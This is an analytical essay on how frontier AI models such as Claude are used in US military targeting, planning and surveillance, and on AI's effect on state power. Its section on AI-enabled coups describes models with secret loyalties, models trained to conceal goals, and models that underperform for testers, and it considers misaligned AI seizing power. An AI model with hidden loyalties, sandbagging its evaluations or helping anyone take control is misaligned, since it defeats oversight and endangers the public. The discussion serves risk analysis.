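# Advanced AI as an instrument of war, intelligence and state power, and who should set its limits

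## How AI systems came into war, intelligence and government

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Developers train them on very large collections of text, code and images, and the same model can draft a letter, write software or search reports. A frontier developer is a company or public body that trains such models; the American ones include OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic. Since late 2024 the US military and intelligence agencies have run frontier models on secret networks, and in 2026 the military used Anthropic's model, Claude, during its war against Iran. Civilian government uses the models too. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* reports that, by Anthropic's own count, around 500 federal, state and local bodies use Claude.

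Some writers argue that AI systems may soon be the most powerful instruments a state has, because they could do work that rulers have always needed soldiers, analysts and officials to do. If so, who controls the developers and decides how the systems may be used could matter more in the long run than the outcome of any single military campaign. The sections below examine each premise of that argument.

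The Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now also calls itself, wrote in its AI strategy that AI would "re-define the character of military affairs" within a decade. In November 2026 it renamed its AI office the Superintelligence Office without changing the office's mission, according to UA.News' *Pentagon renames AI office the Superintelligence Office*. The demonstrated uses of these systems today are more modest, and many of them are office work.

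### From the developer to the classified network

Several companies handle a commercial model before a soldier can use it. The developer trains it, and a cloud provider runs it on servers that the government has cleared for secret material. An integrator, a contractor that combines software from many suppliers into one system, connects it to the agency's data. The end user, such as an analyst at a regional command, types into the integrator's program and does not need to deal with the developer.

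Anthropic was the first developer to get a frontier model this far, partly because of Amazon. Amazon had worked with the intelligence agencies since 2013 and had built secure computing centres for them. In 2023 and 2024 it invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. The investment made it easier for Anthropic to get in, according to an unnamed person in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*, which reprints a Washington Post report. In November 2024 the two companies partnered with Palantir, a data-analysis firm that mainly serves government and defence customers. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) reported that Claude would run on Amazon's servers inside one of Palantir's most strictly vetted systems, cleared for information up to "secret".

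For more than a year Claude had little competition on the Pentagon's classified networks. Palantir's software lets a business customer pick a model from a catalogue, but few models are available on classified networks, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the think tank CSIS. The Pentagon had signed contracts of up to $200 million each with four American developers in July 2025, according to *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress by Harris and Cho. Getting a rival's model through the security reviews was harder. One specialist told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office inside the Pentagon takes many months.

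What the user may then do with the model depends partly on the terms of sale. A developer's usage policy lists what its customers may not do with its models. *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review*, from Straight Arrow News, reports that Anthropic's public policy forbids customers to develop weapons, facilitate violence or carry out certain kinds of surveillance. Its military customers evidently had looser terms. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), lists operational planning and cyber operations among the work Claude does for the department, and insists on only two exceptions. One is mass domestic surveillance, the collection or analysis of data on a country's own residents at population scale and without individual suspicion. The other is fully autonomous weapons, which, once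 activated, select and attack targets without further human decision.

A lawful-use clause is a contract term that lets the customer use a model for anything the law does not forbid. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his officials to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services within 180 days. The order intensified a contract dispute with Anthropic. Hegseth also told officials to use models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Such policies let the seller prohibit many uses that the law allows, whereas a lawful-use clause leaves the law as the only limit, which the customer's lawyers are the first to interpret.

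### What the models do

Most of the public record concerns the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that puts intelligence from many sources on a single map and lets officers plan and order strikes from it. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 because drones over Iraq and Afghanistan were recording more video than its analysts could watch. An executive of the satellite firm Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. Image-recognition models, which are narrower than Claude, now mark vehicles and other objects for a human to check. Language models came later, and a former Maven technology chief says they can take in thousands of those marks and find patterns across time.

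Maven also proposes targets and ways of hitting them. In the department's demonstrations, a user selects an object that the software has detected and compares the aircraft or missiles within reach by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user can then order the strike and watch the result in the same program. The best figure for the labour saved comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used roughly 20 people to match a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had drawn on more than 2,000. Those exercises mostly took place before Claude was added, so the saving came from image recognition and from joining up data. One unnamed official estimates that language models have since made targeting another five times faster.

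There is less on-record testimony about AI's use in planning. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command (the US headquarters for the Middle East), has said that AI lets his planners do hours or days of work in seconds. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) reports his statement and describes the planning process. A commander asks for options. Intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets and lists of places not to strike. A weapons specialist matches targets with munitions, a lawyer explains the consequences of various strikes, planners turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff write the orders. Maven shortens at least some of these steps. Department policy still requires humans to select every target.

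Captain Ryan Hetrick of the Pentagon's generative-AI task force said that his team and soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division had built an AI agent, a model that carries out a series of steps by itself. He said it cut one cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* reports his claim and also describes an administrative tool, an Army chatbot called Staff Sgt. Star. Recruiters ask it which waiver an applicant needs and how to process it. Both accounts come from people presenting their own side's tools, and neither includes an outside check.

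The widest deployment is even more mundane. *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that a departmental platform, GenAI.mil, offers ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini to three million military and civilian staff. Even inside Maven, much of the work is routine. Emmy Probasco, a researcher who follows the system, said on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* that AI is really good at writing the daily report to the command centre, and that some of what Maven does involves no AI. On the same programme, the political scientist Henry Farrell called AI in its current form a bureaucratic technology. States run on bureaucracy, so a tool that does clerical work across a whole government could matter a great deal even if it were never used in a weapon.

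### Venezuela and Iran

Two operations in early 2026 brought Claude's military role to public notice, and the evidence about them is of uneven quality.

In early January American forces raided Venezuela and captured its leader, Nicolás Maduro. On 13 February the Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the forces had used Claude through Palantir's software. Reuters could not immediately verify the report (*US used Anthropic's Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports*, 2026). Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) cites an unnamed senior official who said an Anthropic executive had asked a Palantir executive whether Claude had played a part in the raid. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has since said on a podcast that the inquiry made him fear the software might refuse in "the next fight like this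 one" (Fortune, 2026).

His alarm strongly suggests that the military had come to rely on Claude, but it does not show what Claude did in Caracas. Anthropic called its question routine, would not say whether any mission had involved Claude, and told Reuters that it had not discussed specific operations with the Pentagon. Claude was therefore probably used in the raid, but its contribution is unknown. If the accounts are right, Anthropic had to ask the integrator what Claude had been doing, which suggests that a developer can see little of how its model is used through an integrator.

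The United States and Israel began their strikes on Iran on 28 February, hours after President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. On 17 March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, confirmed that Anthropic products were in use in the Iran operations and said it would take more than a month to start moving away from them, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). At a Palantir conference on 12 March, he had described Maven's part in the war. The system combined radar signals, drone and satellite images and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

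Accounts of Claude's own role there come from press reports that cite no named officials. According to a Washington Post report summarised by The Decoder, Maven, with Claude embedded in it, suggested hundreds of targets, supplied coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal passage that lists Claude's uses as "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". Defense One describes a smaller role. It argues that the parts of Maven that fuse data and assess damage are older than any language model, and that Claude makes no targeting recommendations directly but works more like a sophisticated interface to the other modules. These accounts are easier to reconcile than they seem, because the system that suggested the targets was Maven, which contains many models. Neither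 official statements nor leaks link Claude to a particular target.

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign against Iran, ten times what CSIS says was possible before Maven, and more than 13,000 in 38 days. Software was only part of the reason, because Iran's air defences were largely out of action, as the defence analyst Bryan Clark pointed out on ChinaTalk.

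One missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 175 people. The Pentagon's preliminary investigation found that the building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base but had been fenced off from it by 2016, a change the Defense Intelligence Agency had apparently missed. Defense One concludes that the military was selecting targets faster than it was checking them. That may be right, but an outdated database entry could have led to the same deaths in a slower war, and nothing in the reported finding implicates Claude.

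### A civilian product with many uses

Private firms have long made weapons for governments, but frontier AI companies build for the commercial market first. Elly Rostoum writes for CEPA, a policy institute, that the Pentagon used to build its critical technologies itself or tightly control their production, whereas frontier models come from companies with shareholders around the world and their own policies. Hegseth's strategy assumes that the public will get new models first, since it calls for the military to have them within 30 days of their public release. Private users may also get more out of them. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), a US official says that 20 minutes with a private Claude subscription covers work that takes four hours on government systems, where the official cannot build agents.

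A frontier model also has no fixed function, unlike a jet engine. Olson notes that the model the military used in the war in Iran will help with a marketing email or a dinner recipe. Neither buyer nor seller can list the uses in advance, so they argue over general words such as "lawful" and "surveillance".

The same generality lets one supplier's model spread through a customer's software until it is hard to remove. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Palantir had built many of Maven's prompts and workflows with Claude (*Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*, 2026). After the department broke with Anthropic, Michael told reporters in September that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models, that Maven had switched months earlier, and that its users preferred ChatGPT. He led the department's side of the dispute and has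 a motive to make these claims, but if his figures are roughly right, the Pentagon replaced its only classified supplier in little more than half a year. That would mean it depended on Anthropic less than his alarm after the Maduro raid implied.

### From refusing the work to arguing over its terms

Developers and their employees were arguing over military AI well before Claude existed. Google was an early partner in Project Maven, but in 2018 it withdrew after employees protested, and it pledged to keep its AI out of weapons and surveillance. Palantir took its place, and by May 2025 the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract had passed $1 billion.

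Google dropped the pledge in 2025, according to *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* by Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues. By May 2026 the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from Google, xAI and six other technology companies in its classified systems. OpenAI also works for the department, and says its contracts do not allow mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions. It published those limits in July 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

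Anthropic has not refused military work either. Amodei boasts that the company was the first to reach the classified networks and says it never objected to a particular military operation. Dorsey and colleagues, who broadly sympathise with its position, still call its limits "quite minimal". They point out that the ban on surveillance presumably doesn't cover citizens of other countries, and that the ban on autonomous weapons may allow targeting software that keeps a human nominally in charge. In 2018, Google's protesters wanted their employer out of the business of war altogether. The leading American developers have since taken on military work, and their remaining dispute with the Pentagon is over who may decide which uses are excluded.

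## What changes when force and administration no longer depend on people

State power is the capacity to make people do things such as pay a tax, leave a square or report for military service. No ruler has been able to do this alone. Somebody has to collect the tax and clear the square, and that person can refuse, stall, do the job badly or tell a newspaper. Earlier weapons made soldiers more dangerous, but rulers still needed soldiers to use them. A machine that could do a soldier's or an official's whole job would replace a person who might have refused, which is the main reason some writers think AI differs from earlier instruments of state.

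### Why rulers have needed other people

Selectorate theory describes this dependence fairly precisely. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set out the theory in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The selectorate is everyone with some say in who rules, and the winning coalition is the smaller group whose support the ruler needs. A ruler stays in power as long as the members of that coalition expect to get more from him than from a challenger. In a democracy, the coalition is roughly as many voters as it takes to win an election. In a dictatorship, it may be a few dozen generals, police chiefs and party bosses.

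The size of the coalition affects what the ruler spends money on. A ruler with a billion dollars to keep his supporters loyal can give them ten million dollars each if he needs a hundred of them, and they will hardly care about the state of the schools. If he needs ten million of them, each would get only a hundred dollars, and he does better to spend the money on roads and courts that everybody uses. The theory predates the current technology, but it applies to automation because a ruler who can do without a group of people no longer has to keep them satisfied.

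Soldiers and police matter to a ruler mostly because they might refuse to use force at a critical moment. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government. The authorities had assembled thousands of police, soldiers and factory militiamen, though some militiamen had failed to report. The local commanders had no clear instructions from Berlin and held their forces back, and nobody fired. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. In August 1991 hard-line Soviet officials detained President Gorbachev, sent tanks into Moscow and planned to storm the Russian parliament, where Boris Yeltsin had gathered his supporters. Officers of the KGB's Alpha unit, which was supposed to lead the assault, balked. The attack never took place, and the coup collapsed on its third day.

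In May 1989, by contrast, General Xu Qinxian, who commanded China's 38th Army, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. His superiors replaced him, the 38th Army went in under other officers, and soldiers killed at least hundreds of people. Xu's refusal did not stop the operation, because the government could find someone else to give the orders and enough men to follow them.

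### The security apparatus without people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to AI. The paper argues that a government keeps its power through a security apparatus (the police, intelligence services and military). Because people staff it, the government cannot do too much harm to them or to the part of the population they come from. If it does, they can overthrow it or stand aside while somebody else does. They can also use their discretion to refuse a particular order, individually or as a whole organisation.

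AI could automate much of the state's security apparatus and make it more powerful through wider surveillance and autonomous military units. A government whose forces are mostly machines has less reason to fear mutiny, because fewer people are in a position to refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues also expect revolution to weaken as a population's last resort, since a state with good enough AI might predict unrest and break it up before it becomes dangerous.

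In this account, states automate because their rivals do and because machines are cheaper than officials, even if nobody wants to become a dictator. Leaders also gain control, because AI systems, if they can be controlled at all, do not take bribes, build their own power bases or challenge authority out of conviction. Most citizens would welcome officials who cannot take bribes, but a government that buys AI systems for that reason also gets officials that cannot object on grounds of conscience.

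The argument also extends to taxation. Kulveit and colleagues trace public education and broad political rights partly to the state's need for skilled workers, taxpayers and motivated soldiers. They point to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less accountable to their citizens. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would likewise have less reason to invest in its people or listen to them.

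The comparison offers only limited evidence. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so a state may keep institutions it acquired under earlier conditions. The bleakest outcome in the paper is a state that treats its own citizens as a nuisance to be managed. There can be no direct evidence for that yet, because every state so far has depended on people.

A more serious reply is that human soldiers have carried out massacres and genocides, often with little sign of reluctance. Kulveit and colleagues accept this, but answer that the regimes responsible still relied on people, which left those people some influence and eventually brought down regimes that failed to meet basic needs. Such regimes killed many people before they fell, however. Machines might even behave better than soldiers in some respects, since they do not panic, loot or take revenge. The reply is therefore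 a good argument against the belief that human soldiers are humane. But the argument about power depends only on the weaker claim that human forces are sometimes unreliable for a ruler who wants to break the law. Leipzig and Moscow support that claim, though Beijing shows that a ruler's forces may still obey.

### Which weapons are fully autonomous

The Pentagon calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). Human Rights Watch (2023), which wants a treaty to restrict such weapons, noted that the 2023 revision changed the 2012 definition only by dropping the word "human" before "operator". The definition is broad enough to cover weapons that a person supervises and can stop. A fully autonomous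 weapon in the narrower sense needs no human decision after activation.

Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* explains the categories with examples. The categories differ mainly in what the operator still has to do.

| Kind of weapon | Who selects the target | What the operator can still do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely operated | A person, usually through a video link | Steer the weapon and decide whether to attack | Early Switchblade 600 drones, which people piloted until the final dive |
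| Semi-autonomous | A person, who picks a target or a specific group of targets | Withhold approval | Altius drones, as the military reportedly uses them |
| Supervised autonomous | The weapon | Watch, and stop it in time | Altius drones, as their maker markets them |
| Unsupervised autonomous | The weapon | Nothing, once it is on its way | Harpy, an Israeli drone of the 1990s that attacks radar transmitters |

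The Altius, a drone made by the defence company Anduril, appears twice because its users can run it either way. It can carry out a whole mission by itself, but in a 2023 interview Anduril's chief executive described a procedure in which the operator makes the final decision. An inspector who looked only at the hardware could not tell which kind of weapon it was, and a commander could switch it from one kind to the other by changing the procedure, perhaps overnight.

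Even the phrase "specific group of targets" is ambiguous. Just Security gives the hypothetical example of a drone swarm launched against a particular tank formation, which scatters before the drones arrive. If the swarm then hunts for individual tanks nearby, it is unclear whether a person has selected those targets.

The most autonomous weapons in the table are probably already in use, though most of the evidence comes from parties to a war. Ukrainian intelligence says that Russia's V2U drone, deployed in February 2025, can find and attack targets without an operator. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* reports a Ukrainian developer's claim in June 2026 that ten drones had identified and attacked Russian soldiers while cut off from their communications link. In July a drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian commanders found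 a computer chip and cameras on board but apparently no antenna, and concluded that nobody had been steering it.

Missile defence is the hard case for any rule against autonomous weapons. A warship may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, so a human who had to approve each shot would often be too late. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun, has an automatic mode in which it can detect the missile, classify it as a threat and fire. The crew can only interrupt it. That makes it an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition, but few people who want to ban autonomous weapons want to ban this one. It protects a single ship, shoots at objects rather than people and has a short range.

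Human involvement doesn't always help, either. In March 2003 an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both men on board. The system had classified the aircraft as a hostile missile, and the crew accepted the classification.

The definition of autonomous weapons includes the Phalanx, a gun that hardly matters to an argument about state power because nobody could seize a capital with it. The definition excludes the teams of drones that Anduril describes, which a single person commands, if that person approves every strike. Those drones might matter a good deal, because a ruler who once needed hundreds of soldiers to go along with an order would now need one person. The important number is how many people have to consent, and a rule that keeps a human in the loop can leave that number very small.

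### What American policy requires

The American rules are in Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy first issued in 2012. This account follows the January 2023 text in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). President Trump ordered an update in June 2026, which may have changed some details. It was due by early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

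Designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They must test the weapons under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further instructions. Trained operators need a clear way to switch its functions on and off, and everyone involved must follow the law of war.

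Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and from three before they reach the troops. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times. The third official is the head of research for development and the head of acquisition for fielding.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review. So are supervised weapons, such as the Phalanx gun, that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided they target equipment and not people. The 2023 text extended a similar exemption to weapons that protect unmanned vehicles. The analyst Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that this change makes it easier to develop an armed robot. The directive does not cover cyber weapons or mines.

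The directive does not require a human in the loop, although officials and commentators often say it does. Horowitz (2025), who was the Pentagon official in charge of the 2023 revision, tries to correct this mistake in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Before that revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* had pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in department policy. There is also no agreed definition of "appropriate" human judgment. American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on the situation.

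According to Just Security, the American military does not appear to authorise any fully autonomous weapon for offensive use, and no reports suggest otherwise, but the Pentagon has never said so directly. Such use requires an approval that officials have so far not given, under a policy that the Pentagon can rewrite without asking Congress.

### Weapons that fail and weapons that obey

Critics of autonomous weapons make two objections that are easy to confuse. One is that the weapons are unreliable and will kill the wrong people. The other is that they will do exactly what their commander wants, even when human soldiers would refuse.

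Most of the public argument in Washington is about AI's unreliability. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth a week after the president's order. He worried that a hurried update to the directive would reduce testing and the scope for human judgment, and put American and allied troops at risk. The questions listed by his office include how the new directive will prevent friendly fire.

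There is some evidence for the worry. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six of the ten had identified risks in using their systems in the field. Careful teams look for risks and find them, so it is more troubling that three officials didn't know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously after deployment. The division that helps teach the department's guidelines on responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts.

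Progress in AI should weaken this objection. Systems that perceive better and make fewer mistakes will pass more tests, and at some point they may tell a tank from a bus more accurately than a frightened nineteen-year-old soldier. The improvement won't be smooth, because an enemy can deceive a weapon with camouflage or jamming, and a weapon that keeps learning after deployment may no longer behave as it did when testers approved it. But these are engineering problems, and armies have strong reasons to work on them.

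The danger of obedient weapons grows as they become more reliable. An unreliable drone is of little use to someone planning a coup, who needs it to recognise the right building and hold a street against a crowd. People who oppose autonomous weapons only because they malfunction will have no objection left once these work reliably, which is when the weapons' obedience is most dangerous.

An AI model that understands law might recognise an illegal order more dependably than a conscript does, and developers could train it to refuse. The White House's June order, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), instead calls for AI that is steerable and controllable and that respects the chain of command. It defines the chain of command as serving "a lawful objective", so it does not demand obedience to every order. But it defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal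 behaviour to pursue "a given set of objectives", without specifying who gives those objectives or what happens if they are unlawful.

The government has a good case for wanting weapons that don't judge their orders. According to the memorandum, public trust in the military rests on an unbroken line of accountability from voters through civilian leaders to the people who carry out a mission. A weapon that decided for itself whether to follow orders would break that line. Whoever trained it to refuse certain orders would have a veto over an elected government without being elected. But the line has never been completely unbroken, because soldiers have a duty to refuse plainly illegal orders. If machines replace soldiers without taking on that duty, commanders will have more power than the law ever gave them.

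### How a small group could take over a state

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar of the research group Forethought, is about deliberate attempts to seize power. There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. They have been rare in mature democracies, partly because soldiers there are loyal to the institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. In an AI-enabled coup, a small group seizes power by relying on AI systems instead of human supporters. The paper covers systems that surpass the best human experts at tasks such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, together with robots that can replace soldiers. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar wrote in April 2025 that the risks they describe depended on AI much more advanced than anything then available.

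Their first risk factor is singular loyalty, an AI workforce openly built to obey one leader or a small group above law and office. This could happen without a conspiracy. In one of their scenarios, a military buys robots to replace its soldiers as tension with a rival power rises. The head of state is the commander-in-chief, so his demand that the robots obey him sounds reasonable. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict, so in some situations the robots will carry out his illegal orders.

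Writing a better rule is difficult. In a constitutional crisis, the courts and the president may disagree about what the law is, and a machine in the field may not have enough information to determine which is right. People will also hesitate to buy a weapon that might refuse an order a general insists is legal. Yet Forethought thinks such weapons would be needed to prevent a coup.

A secret loyalty is an AI system's hidden disposition to serve one actor while appearing to serve its institution. Forethought considers executives at a leading developer the most likely source, though a government official or a foreign state might also attempt it. An executive could replace his researchers with AI systems that obey him and have them build the loyalty into the next model. That model would pass the loyalty on to its successors, and the military could eventually buy one of them. Even a thorough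 inspection at purchase might then come years too late.

In proof-of-concept experiments, researchers have deliberately trained models to conceal a goal until they can act on it. Forethought acknowledges that such deception was still basic and easy to discover in 2025, and would have been hard to slip into a prominent model unnoticed. Detection methods are also improving. The experiments do not show that an executive could hide such a goal from well-equipped outside auditors. That would depend largely on whether the auditors had comparable AI and enough access to the model.

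Forethought's third factor is exclusive access, where only a few people can use the most capable systems. Rising costs may leave fewer developers at the frontier, and the first to automate its own research could pull far ahead. A government might also merge the leading projects in the name of security. Access may also narrow within each developer, as employees could lose the use of dangerous capabilities and later lose their jobs to AI, while the chief executive keeps full access. Those left with access could design weapons in secret, break into the military's machines, or get expert help in legally dismantling checks on their power.

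Each of these conditions makes the others easier to bring about. An executive whose AI researchers answer only to him can order them to plant a secret loyalty in a model, which human researchers might have reported. A head of state with the best AI adviser can ask it how to get obedient systems into the army and whether they are obedient enough yet. A secretly loyal model can also give its hidden master exclusive access to its full abilities by underperforming for everyone else, including the people who test it.

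Forethought names heads of state, company leaders and military officials as the people most likely to plot to seize power. Heads of state lawfully command the armed forces and can openly ask for machines that obey them, but they usually need a company to build those machines. Chief executives have the models months before the public does and direct the people who train them, but they have no legal authority over anyone outside the firm. The greater danger from governments is therefore AI that is openly loyal to a leader, while the greater danger from companies is AI that is secretly loyal to one. Either group could also end up with exclusive access to advanced AI. People who worry about only one of these groups will be tempted to give the other more control.

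### Disloyal machines, rival developers and half-automated armies

A plotter who relies on AI systems has to trust them, and he might be wrong to. If developers cannot reliably give an AI system the goals they intend, a system that helps him take power may later remove him. Forethought accepts this, and thinks a coup with covertly misaligned AI might well succeed at first, before the AI systems took power themselves. So misalignment does not protect the rest of the population, who lose whether the plotter or the AI systems end up in control. The risk might deter a well-informed plotter, but only if he takes it seriously, and people who attempt coups are not usually cautious.

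Rival developers offer more protection. Forethought agrees that a small group would still find it hard to take over a country if many people had access to the best systems, and it considers the risk significantly higher when a single project leads. A company that planted a secret loyalty in its models would have to hide it from competitors with models nearly as good. In 2026 the Pentagon was buying from several developers, which made it less likely that one company's hidden flaw could disable or subvert all its AI systems.

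Competition restrains a head of state much less, because he is the customer. If one developer refuses to build what he wants, he can go to another. The Pentagon's quick replacement of Claude, if the Pentagon's own figures are right, suggests that a single supplier's refusal does not delay a determined government for long. Much as with soldiers, enough suppliers have to refuse at the same time for refusal to work.

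The strongest objection is that automation will be partial for a long time. Armies will keep human officers, mechanics and lorry drivers, any of whom could obstruct a coup. Forethought answers that a plotter doesn't need the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the rest from intervening. That is true of past coups, but it may not be true of one carried out by robots. The rest of an army often stands aside because its officers are waiting to see which of their colleagues will win, and they might be less willing to wait if they faced a few battalions of robots. The robots would also still need people to deliver their fuel and ammunition.

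Even partial automation would reduce the number of accomplices a plotter would need. In the Army's exercises, roughly 20 people matched a targeting cell of 2,000. They were practising ordinary military work, but a plotter could hand-pick a group that small. He could not do that with 2,000 people, and one of them would probably talk.

It is hard to judge how soon armies will no longer depend on people. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports that on 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and supply autonomous systems across the military, arguing that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it". The war in Ukraine gives him a reason to hurry, since by one estimate drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties there. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous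 Warfare Through Project Agincourt* notes that the command is still a concept with a target date of October 2027, and that the Senate would have to confirm its commander. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by December its planners had set themselves near-term deadlines.

The order in which machines take over military jobs may matter as much as the speed. The Army's list for faster fielding by fiscal year 2028 includes autonomous artillery, combat vehicles, reconnaissance and supply boats. These would be useful against a foreign army, but the supply boats would not help anyone seize a capital. A coup depends on other work, such as guarding the seat of government, running military communications and policing the streets. If human soldiers and police still do those jobs, they could keep much of their power to refuse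 orders, even in an otherwise heavily automated army.

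## Mass surveillance that is legal but used to be impractical

Rulers have needed people to watch the population as well as to police it. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 90,000 full-time staff and well over 150,000 informants in a country of 16 million. Few governments could afford surveillance on that scale, and those that could still had to choose whom to follow. In 2012 Justice Samuel Alito of the US Supreme Court wrote, in a case about a GPS tracker on a suspect's car, that before computers the greatest protections of privacy had been "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical".

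Those practical protections were weakening long before language models. Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, estimated that following one suspect covertly by car cost $275 an hour, while a GPS tracker left in place for 28 days cost about 36 cents an hour. But cheap collection gave agencies more material than their staff could read. In *Thanks to Anthropic for Exposing the Trump/Hegseth Plans for Mass Surveillance* (Dorf on Law), the law professor Michael Dorf compares the surveillance of that period to spear-fishing, which endangered a known target but let everybody else escape. Dorf thinks AI removes that protection, because it can search data many orders of magnitude faster than people can.

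### How AI joins scattered records

When somebody opens a weather app that carries ads, an automated auction sells the ad space in milliseconds. The ad network broadcasts details such as the phone's location to attract bids. Data brokers can combine these details with records in which people have given their name, email address or income, according to Engadget's *Don’t be surprised that the FBI is buying your location data*.

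A location trail can identify a person even if it carries no name. A phone's overnight location is probably its owner's home, and a property register may show who lives there. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013) examined fifteen months of phone-location data on 1.5 million people. Four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95% of them.

Ordinary databases could already do part of the work of profiling people. The rest needed a clerk to establish that the J. Smith on a lease was the Jane Smith who had signed a petition, read her posts for her political opinions, and write a summary that an official could use. A language model can do all of this for one person after another. Anthropic argued in its statement on the contract dispute that powerful AI can assemble such scattered data into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life, automatically and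 at massive scale. The statement gave no example of an agency doing this. The profiles may also be wrong, since a model can mistake two Jane Smiths for the same person and write a fluent summary that mixes their details.

### What counts as mass domestic surveillance

Mass surveillance is surveillance of a country's own residents that covers the population at large and requires no individual suspicion. This definition excludes foreign intelligence, which targets people abroad, although agencies also pick up residents' messages in the process. It also excludes searches under a targeted warrant, because the police must first persuade a judge that they have grounds to search a particular person or place. The definition must also cover analysis as well as collection, since an agency could otherwise buy a broker's records and say it had collected nothing.

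Ordinary data analysis is harder to exclude from the definition. Read literally, it covers a census office that gathers data on everybody without suspecting anybody, and a tax authority that runs every return through fraud-detection software. These normally differ from mass surveillance because the census office publishes totals, not files on individuals, and the tax authority uses returns for the purpose people filed them for. If the police combined those returns with location trails and political posts, they would be conducting mass surveillance without collecting any new data. A workable rule therefore has to restrict how agencies combine and reuse records.

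An agency is conducting mass surveillance if it buys location data on a whole city and searches it for unusual behaviour, but not if it buys only the location history of one suspect's phone, even if it should have asked for a warrant.

Searches of foreign-intelligence databases for residents' names mostly fall outside the definition of mass domestic surveillance today, because an agent looks for a particular person and the numbers are small. But the numbers could grow. FBI agents once searched for 19,000 donors to a single congressional campaign. An AI agent that searched for everyone on the voter roll, one name at a time, would plainly meet the definition.

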